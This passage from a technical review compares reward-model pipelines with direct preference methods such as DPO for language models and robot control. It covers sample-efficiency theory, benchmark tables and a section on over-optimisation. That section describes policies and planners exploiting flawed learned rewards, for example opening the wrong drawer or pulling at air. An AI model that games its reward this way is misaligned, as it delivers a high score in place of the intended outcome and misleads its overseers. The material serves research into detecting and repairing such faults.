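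Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited data when one or both models cannot represent the right answer. They measure a policy by its expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is the quantity both routes are designed to maximise.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
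|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win |

For example, suppose 30% of drawers are stiff and 70% are loose. A hard pull is worth 10 points more than a gentle one on a stiff drawer and 1 point less on a loose one. The reward model can distinguish the two types of drawer, but the policy cannot, so it must pull hard with the same probability on both. On average, a hard pull is worth $0.3\times10-0.7\times1=2.3$ points more. The two-stage pipeline learns both rewards and maximises this average. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that chooses each pull half the time, it pulls hard 91% of the time.

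DPO fits the policy to people's choices. People almost always choose the hard pull on stiff drawers and choose it 27% of the time on loose ones, or 49% of the time overall, so the DPO policy pulls hard only 49% of the time. A choice between two pulls shows which one is better but gives little information about whether it is better by 5 points or by 10. Fresh comparisons do not help in this example, because people would still choose the hard pull 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to close the gap even with a carefully designed rule for choosing the pairs.

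If instead the policy can distinguish the drawers but the reward model cannot, the result reverses. The reward model assigns the two pulls about equal reward, so the two-stage policy pulls hard about half the time on every drawer. DPO learns to pull hard on stiff drawers nearly always and on loose ones 27% of the time, which is the best policy for this $\beta$.

When the reward model and the policy are both too simple but can express the same differences in reward, the two routes produce equally good policies. Online DPO can then beat both, because it collects comparisons of the behaviour its current policy produces and fits that behaviour most closely.

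Shi and colleagues tested these cases on a small language model, GPT-2 Large, with another model acting as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, the two-stage pipeline did better than online DPO. The pipeline in this test used the true reward itself, so the result excludes any error from fitting a reward to comparisons. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better.

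### Why limited data can favour a reward model

Even if both models can represent the right answer, they may need different amounts of data to find it. The best policy weights each action by the value of everything that can follow it. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the value of a first token is

$$q^*(\text{first}) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{q^*(\text{next})/\beta}\right],$$

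where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Suppose neither of two first tokens earns a reward. After one of them, the reference policy is equally likely to continue with a token worth 2 or a token worth 0. After the other, both likely continuations are worth 2. With $\beta=1$, the first tokens have values of 1.43 and 2, so the best policy must make the second one 1.76 times as likely, relative to the reference policy. A reward model can give both first tokens a score of zero. The policy has to learn the difference between them, which depends partly on the habits of the reference policy.

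Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two tokens, in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. If the reward model is fitted to have few non-zero weights, its average squared error in predicting reward differences is at most of the order of $k\log d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The policy also depends on the value of the second token, which involves all the other features, so DPO's error is of the order of $d/n$. With $k=10$, $d=1{,}000$ and a million comparisons, these are about 0.00007 and 0.001, again ignoring constants.

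The example uses a million comparisons because the proof that DPO can do no better applies only once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more. The smaller error also requires a search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a faster method, the proven upper limit on error is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.008 in this example, which is worse than DPO's. Its actual error may be lower, but the bounds establish an advantage over DPO only for the slow search.

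An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the general idea. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same GPT-2 starting point on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward, whether the labels marked the better response or the safer one.

This analysis compares how well each route learns the reward, and assumes that the pipeline's second stage then finds the best policy for that reward. When the pipeline trains a robot, its second stage adds errors but needs no more preference labels. The two-stage pipeline can therefore learn the long-term consequences of actions from unlabelled recordings, while a method that trains only on comparisons has to learn them from the labelled pairs.

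### From single responses to robot segments

Assmus and colleagues state that DPO and similar methods extend only to environments where each action has a predictable result, and require complete trajectories from the same starting state. The reason lies in the relation between a segment's advantages and its rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t r_t - V^*(s_0) + \gamma^L V^*(s_L) + \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]-V^*(s_{t+1})\big).$$

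DPO represents the left side with the policy's probabilities and assumes that people's preferences depend on the rewards on the right. The other terms have to drop out when two trajectories are compared. The starting values cancel if both trajectories start in the same state, the final values are zero if both episodes have ended, and the last sum is zero if transitions are deterministic. Text generation meets all three conditions, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token.

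Robot segments usually start in different states and stop partway through a task, and their outcomes can depend on chance. Suppose pulling a drawer leads to a state worth 8 if the drawer slides and 2 if it sticks, with equal probability. Two trajectories can contain the same pull and differ by 6 points in return. A person who judges by return nearly always prefers the one where the drawer slides, but the policy gives the pull the same probability in both, so training can fit the preference only through the probabilities of later actions.

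Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to tasks with many steps, but only for deterministic environments and complete trajectories. Their version of DPO also learns how often the agent should visit each state and action, rather than the policy's action probabilities. They suggest that the reward is often much simpler than the policy in such tasks, which would favour the two-stage pipeline, but they base this on experience and do not prove it.

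Contrastive preference learning (CPL) avoids the problem by assuming that people judge by the left side of the equation. Its convergence theorem requires unlimited comparisons, so it gives no rate to compare with those for DPO. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Dual-Feedback Actor, which updates a policy directly from preferences in random environments and can generate those preferences from Q-values when rewards are available. Its main theorem identifies the policy that minimises the loss but does not establish how many comparisons the method needs.

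Methods that fit a reward do have sample bounds in random environments. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* proves one for an algorithm that fits a reward and a model of the environment, then trains the policy against a pessimistic version of that reward. The proof assumes that people compare complete trajectories by their total reward. It also assumes that the recordings include behaviour similar to a good policy's, without which no number of comparisons would be enough.

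### Ten robot-arm tasks with 50 and 500 comparisons

Taranovic and colleagues built a benchmark for PAWS that tests the routes with small numbers of comparisons. It covers ten Meta-World tasks with ten training runs each, and all methods use the same policy network. Each comparison uses two new 64-step segments, and the learner receives no other recordings. The table gives average success rates in per cent and the lead over behaviour cloning in percentage points.

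| Method | 50 comparisons | Lead over cloning | 500 comparisons | Lead over cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | – | 57.3 | – |
| CPL | 42.9 | −3.3 | 67.6 | +10.3 |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7 | −0.5 | 59.8 | +2.5 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | +2.7 | 70.7 | +13.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | +3.9 | 73.5 | +16.2 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | +4.6 | 78.3 | +21.0 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | +5.4 | 78.2 | +20.9 |

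With 50 comparisons, neither direct method did better than behaviour cloning. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on a difference between two of these averages is about 3 points at 50 comparisons and 2 points at 500. P-IQL's lead over CPL is larger than the margin of error at both sizes, but its lead over behaviour cloning at 50 comparisons is not.

The four policies that produced the recordings succeeded in 51% of trials on average, and the best succeeded in 95%. With 50 comparisons, every method did about as well as that average or worse. With 500, even PAWS did much worse than the best of the four policies.

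The move from 50 to 500 comparisons also increased the recorded behaviour from 6,400 steps to 64,000. Behaviour cloning, which has no preference loss, gained 11 points, so part of the improvement in the other methods must come from having more movements to imitate. CPL gained 13.6 points more than behaviour cloning, P-IQL 10.7 more and inverse preference learning only 3.0 more.

The results behind the averages vary widely by task. With 500 comparisons, CPL had the highest success rate of any method on Button Press (87%) and Drawer Open (79%). It did worse than P-IQL on five tasks, including Faucet Close (64% against 80%) and Window Close (85% against 97%).

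Neither PAWS nor its variant that weights single steps uses reinforcement learning, yet the variant did worse than P-IQL with 500 comparisons. PAWS's lead over P-IQL therefore does not show that reinforcement learning hurts performance.

### Walking robots and human labellers

On four simulated walking robots, P-IQL did better than CPL every time with 500 comparisons. The table gives the average return per episode.

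| Robot | Best policy in the data | Behaviour cloning | CPL | Inverse preference learning | P-IQL | PAWS, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 935 | 593 | 563 | 634 | 847 | 882 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,499 | 1,085 | 950 | 1,118 | 1,031 | 1,450 |
| Hopper | 788 | 401 | 398 | 385 | 571 | 637 |
| Walker2d | 1,093 | 266 | 446 | 251 | 947 | 1,023 |

CPL beat behaviour cloning only on Walker2d. Taranovic and colleagues' results include three exceptions to their claim that both versions of PAWS beat all the baselines on every robot. The clearest is HalfCheetah with 50 comparisons, where PAWS with the simple network scored 810 and behaviour cloning scored 1,019.

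Taranovic and colleagues also recruited ten people who were not authors. Each compared 50 pairs of videos for Button Press and 50 for Door Open, with no option to call a tie. Each training run used one person's answers, so the results include differences between people.

| Method | Button Press (%) | Door Open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| CPL | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| Inverse preference learning | 47.8 | 76.2 |
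| P-IQL | 53.2 | 64.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2 | 86.0 |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2 | 82.2 |

On Door Open, CPL scored 18 points below behaviour cloning and P-IQL scored 10 points below. Inverse preference learning, which had gained little from computer-generated labels, beat both. Under the strictest statistical correction, the only differences that remained significant were on Door Open, where PAWS with the simple network differed from every baseline except Preference Transformer. These scores can't establish whether human labels are harder to learn from than computer-generated ones, because the segments also differed. Behaviour cloning scored 74% on Door Open here, compared with 48% in the main test with 50 comparisons.

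### Recordings that nobody has compared

Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) averaged 13% on the ten Meta-World tasks with 50 comparisons and 14% with 500. On Ant, its return with 500 comparisons was −424. DPPO relies on unlabelled trajectories, which the benchmark does not provide, so these results are not a fair test of how many comparisons it needs when those trajectories are available.

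P-IQL can also use unlabelled recordings, so its lead over CPL might be larger in a project with hours of recordings but few preference labels.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues use unlabelled recordings to reduce what the comparisons have to teach. Their method first learns, without any preferences, which states and actions tend to follow from each action. It produces a set of features $B(s,a)$ and a policy that takes a vector $z$ as an extra input, where each $z$ stands for a different task. The comparisons then select $z$ by minimising

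$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot b^+}}{e^{z\cdot b^+}+e^{z\cdot b^-}},$$

where $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the average features of the preferred and rejected segments. If these averages are $(0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.5)$ and $z$ is $(1, 0)$, the scores are 0.6 and 0.1, and the predicted preference is 0.62.

The vector has at most a few hundred entries, far fewer than the weights of a neural network, and the search has no false minima while the features stay fixed. A second step adjusts the features and $z$ together. Yang and colleagues report that the method matches or outperforms earlier offline methods with substantially fewer labels. During the search, $z$ also holds the weights of a linear reward, $z\cdot B(s,a)$, although they describe the method as free of a reward model. As Nika and colleagues' bound suggests, the method saves labels because the comparisons only have to determine a simple reward.

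### Why the studies disagree

CPL beat P-IQL in the CPL paper, but trailed it by 12 to 18 percentage points in the experiments for *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* and by 3 to 6 on the PAWS benchmark. At least five differences between the studies could contribute to the conflicting results.

CPL's deficit on this benchmark must have a cause other than the difference in label sources. CPL's own study used labels based on estimated advantages, which suit CPL, but the PAWS labels should have suited it too, because the log-probabilities behind them are equivalent to maximum-entropy advantages.

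The number of comparisons per segment also varies between studies. CPL's largest lead in its own study came when every possible pair of 2,500 segments was labelled. The PAWS benchmark used each segment in only one comparison, and its larger setting had a twentieth as many comparisons as CPL's sparse datasets. The same number of comparisons can therefore cover very different amounts of behaviour. In PAWS, 500 comparisons use 1,000 segments, while 500 comparisons among 100 segments would contain a tenth as many recorded steps.

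When recordings come from policies with different levels of skill, many comparisons mainly show which policy is more skilled. If four policies contribute equal amounts of data, for example, about three-quarters of randomly chosen pairs come from two different policies. Such comparisons help a method that only has to find good segments and imitate them. They are less useful for learning which of two similar actions is better, which matters more when all the data come from one mediocre policy.

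Tuning and implementation can matter more than the choice of route. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists new runs of older methods beside their published scores. On Hopper medium-replay, a transformer reward model followed by the offline algorithm CQL scored 1.8 in the new run and 53.0 in the published one. On Walker medium-replay, the new run scored 38.2 and the published one 1.8. On one HalfCheetah dataset, both scores were 43.5. Taranovic and colleagues ran the baselines with settings that Hejna and colleagues had recommended from experiments with far more comparisons, which may have lowered the scores of both CPL and P-IQL.

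Most of the Meta-World results are also peaks, because Taranovic and colleagues averaged eight neighbouring test points and reported the highest average from training. With 25 rollouts per point, each average has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points when the success rate is 50%, so the highest of many averages will tend to be too high. The researchers tested PAWS every 250 training steps and the baselines every 5,000, so eight points cover 2,000 steps for PAWS and 40,000 for the others. Averaging therefore smooths out a brief peak for a baseline but may not for PAWS. This difference in spacing affects PAWS's lead but not the comparison between CPL and P-IQL.

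Taranovic and colleagues' table of average returns lists identical figures for behaviour cloning and P-IQL on eight of the ten Meta-World tasks, although the two methods' success rates differ by up to 30 points. This looks like a copying error, so the success rates are safer to rely on.

### Savings in labels and savings in computation

None of these results shows that leaving out the reward model reduces the number of comparisons needed. When comparisons are few, the evidence suggests that leaving it out slightly increases the number needed. CPL's average rose by 24.7 points between 50 and 500 comparisons. If it kept rising at the same rate for each tenfold increase, CPL would need about 670 comparisons to match P-IQL's result with 500. At four seconds per answer, the extra comparisons would take about 11 minutes. This estimate could be much too low, because CPL averaged about the same 68%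 with 10,000 comparisons in its own study, which used different data.

The savings in computation are easier to establish. On images, CPL saved about six hours of training per run, while a person can answer 500 comparisons in about half an hour. People answer each comparison once, but a project repeats the computation whenever it retrains the policy, for example to try another setting. An online method such as SP3O also needs new labels for each run.

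## Over-optimisation and the loss of a separate reward model

A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will overrate some behaviour. Reinforcement learning maximises the learned score, so it tends to exploit these errors, and the score can keep rising while the true quality of the behaviour falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Language models trained with direct methods show similar declines, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

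### How far a policy can trust its reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect, using language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of people. A second reward model, the proxy, learned from the gold model's labels, and the researchers tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

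$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. By 7.4 it has fallen back to zero, and the policy is no better than at the start. The usual defence, as Liu and colleagues describe, is to penalise the divergence so that the policy stays close to the reference.

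### A drawer that stays shut

The same problem occurs in robot control. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a planner that searches against a reward model at every step instead of training a policy on it. The planner takes the next 20 actions from a policy cloned from recorded behaviour and makes 256 noisy variations of them. It scores each variation with the reward model, then carries out the first action of their weighted average. In a hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plans. The planner used the exact simulator to predict movements, so errors in those predictions could not explain a bad result.

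In one test, a researcher compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer, and the reward model fitted to these comparisons reached 97% accuracy on held-out ones. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, with an average return of 898. Gentle search against the learned reward opened it in all 20 runs and earned 851. Hard search against the same reward never opened it and earned 216. In one recorded episode, the arm pulled at the air in front of the handle. The fault lay in the learned reward, since hard search with the true reward earned 1,090.

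The high accuracy was misleading because it covered only pairs that the person could tell apart, and the person had marked 55 of the 300 as too close to call. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used only the 245 decided pairs, correctly ordered. A planner has to rank plans that are nearly alike, and easy comparisons do not train the reward model to do that. A different drawer model, trained on 500 computer-generated labels, had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

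Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on the damage. If $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans, the true gain from searching differs from the predicted gain by at most

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on plan $i$ relative to equal weighting. Choosing the single best of 256 plans makes the square root about 16, while weighting the best 64 equally makes it 1.7. With an error spread of 0.5, the true gain can fall short of the prediction by up to 8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

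More labels helped on some tasks. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, hard search no longer lowered the return on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task the return still fell from 977 with gentle search to 319 with hard search. Using half of 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour also raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 834. On a window-opening task, search helped with every number of labels tested.

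### When success and failure rise together

Over-optimisation can also go unnoticed because the policy is improving. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained its policy on Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after Robometer training.

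This happens because the best policy under the penalised training objective gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the outcome's score. Suppose the starting policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and achieves little the rest of the time. If the first two outcomes score 0.6, the third scores 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, their shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it outscores the many attempts that achieve little, even though it does not outscore success.

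This flaw also didn't show up in the overall accuracy. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

### Over-optimisation in direct methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, all of which train a language model directly on comparisons. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summaries better than those in the dataset.

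For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training. The smallest model declined almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, and Bakshi and Bose used a curve of that kind for their planner. The shared rise and fall is therefore better established than any exact formula for it.

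The standard training measurements did not indicate over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward each had little correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both the training measurements and the win rate.

### What goes wrong without a score to exploit

In the two-stage pipeline, the policy finds the reward model's errors by trying behaviour outside the comparisons. In a method like DPO, the implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so training that raises this score for a bad response also makes the policy more likely to produce it, without any such search. As in contrastive preference learning, the comparisons leave the probability of unseen behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small artificial task with one comparison between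 two trajectories, where all three methods moved substantial probability to trajectories outside that comparison.

The shape of the loss can make this worse. When every answer agrees, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap $z$ between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses widens. IPO minimises $(z-1)^2$, which is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises if the gap widens further. This may explain why IPO declined less.

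A policy can also learn a shortcut. If people often prefer longer summaries, it can match many of their choices by favouring length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference policy. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation in DPO was still a research problem in 2026. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them cautiously, favouring responses on which they agree. In problems small enough to store in a table, the number of comparisons this method needs depends on how well the data cover one good policy. DPO's guarantees, by contrast, require the data to cover every policy.

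It is less clear whether direct methods over-optimise in control tasks. The performance of inverse preference learning often peaked and then fell, but Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the reward and policy changing together. To distinguish that instability from over-optimisation, researchers would need to track both the implicit reward and the true return of the policy's new behaviour. Yang and colleagues' *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* lists two remedies from 2025 for the two-stage pipeline. STAR regularises the margins between preferred and rejected behaviour, and DTR uses a sequence model to limit the joining of pieces from different recordings.

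### Scoring behaviour that nobody has compared

A separate reward model can score new recordings without more human answers. Direct methods can do this too, using the implicit reward from a Q-function or the log-probability of the actions under a policy. However, a policy's score depends on which actions the policy tends to take. If it always grips the drawer handle from the left, it gives a grip from the right a low score, even if that grip works just as well.

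Most tests of how well implicit rewards generalise use language models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that DPO's implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as an explicit reward model did. In five settings unlike the training data, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The explicit models had an added layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked a pair of responses correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

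| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
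| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did much worse than the explicit reward when similar content appeared in different words, but better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. In a simpler test, the models learned from a few fixed phrases to prefer agreement over disagreement. When the researchers reworded those phrases, explicit rewards ranked every pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

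A one-word response shows why. A language model has a separate set of output weights for each word. If its internal representations are held fixed, a DPO comparison changes only the weights of the two words compared. Two words that never appeared in training keep their original relative probabilities, so the implicit reward is the same for both, even if one is better. An explicit reward model can still identify the better word if it represents the new words much like familiar ones. A robot policy with continuous actions has no separate output weights for each action, so this explanation may not apply to it.

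Razin and colleagues also ruled out the idea that implicit rewards perform poorly because the model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, even though the policy that defined it never produced a correct route.

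### Training a second policy

A team can reuse a separate reward model to train a policy for a new robot or a different drawer, but the new policy may not work. *FLoRA* (2025) warns that learned rewards can fail to train new agents from scratch because they depend heavily on which comparisons people made. Adapting a reward model to a few new comparisons can also make it perform worse on the original task. To address this, FLoRA keeps the main reward model and adjusts only a small number of parameters.

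An implicit reward from contrastive preference learning is less useful here. Maximising it in the original environment, under the same maximum-entropy objective, reproduces the policy it came from, including any errors. It also describes which actions were best in that environment, so it can be wrong for a heavier drawer. Inverse preference learning can in principle do better because its Q-function implies a reward for each step, although that reward is only as accurate as the Q-values used to compute it.

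Razin and colleagues also found that explicit rewards separated responses more widely, relative to the overall spread of scores, than implicit rewards did. On new examples from the chat dataset, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier theoretical work shows that small gaps slow reinforcement learning.

### Checking and repairing the reward

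Held-out comparisons can test either kind of reward, but high accuracy was a poor guide in the planner, drawer and summarisation experiments. Testing the reward on the behaviour that optimisation will choose between is more informative, and a separate reward model allows this before any policy trains on it. Luo and colleagues scored trial runs from the starting policy and checked whether any type of failure outscored the outcomes it could replace. On a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training on that layout raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

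They could then repair the reward without collecting new labels. Before scoring a run, they redrew the images so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earned no reward. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points, but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points.

A direct method allows some inspection, such as the check of how closely implicit reward followed length. But the policy and its implicit reward change together, so there is no finished reward to test before the policy learns from it. Fixing a fault found by inspection also means retraining the policy.

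### What direct methods avoid

Contrastive preference learning has no critic that could spread a reward error to earlier states. Inverse preference learning still carries some of this risk, but it replaces the reward network's many settings with one main setting, the strength of its penalty.

Direct methods also avoid tuning reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward. Hejna and colleagues found PPO hard to tune on their robot tasks because it was very sensitive to the strength of the divergence penalty. They suggest that the divergence is unstable when actions are continuous, and that long tasks make the gradients noisier.

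Direct methods need no stopping rule for a reward model, but they still need one for the policy. In the summarisation experiments, the usual training measurements were little help in deciding when to stop.
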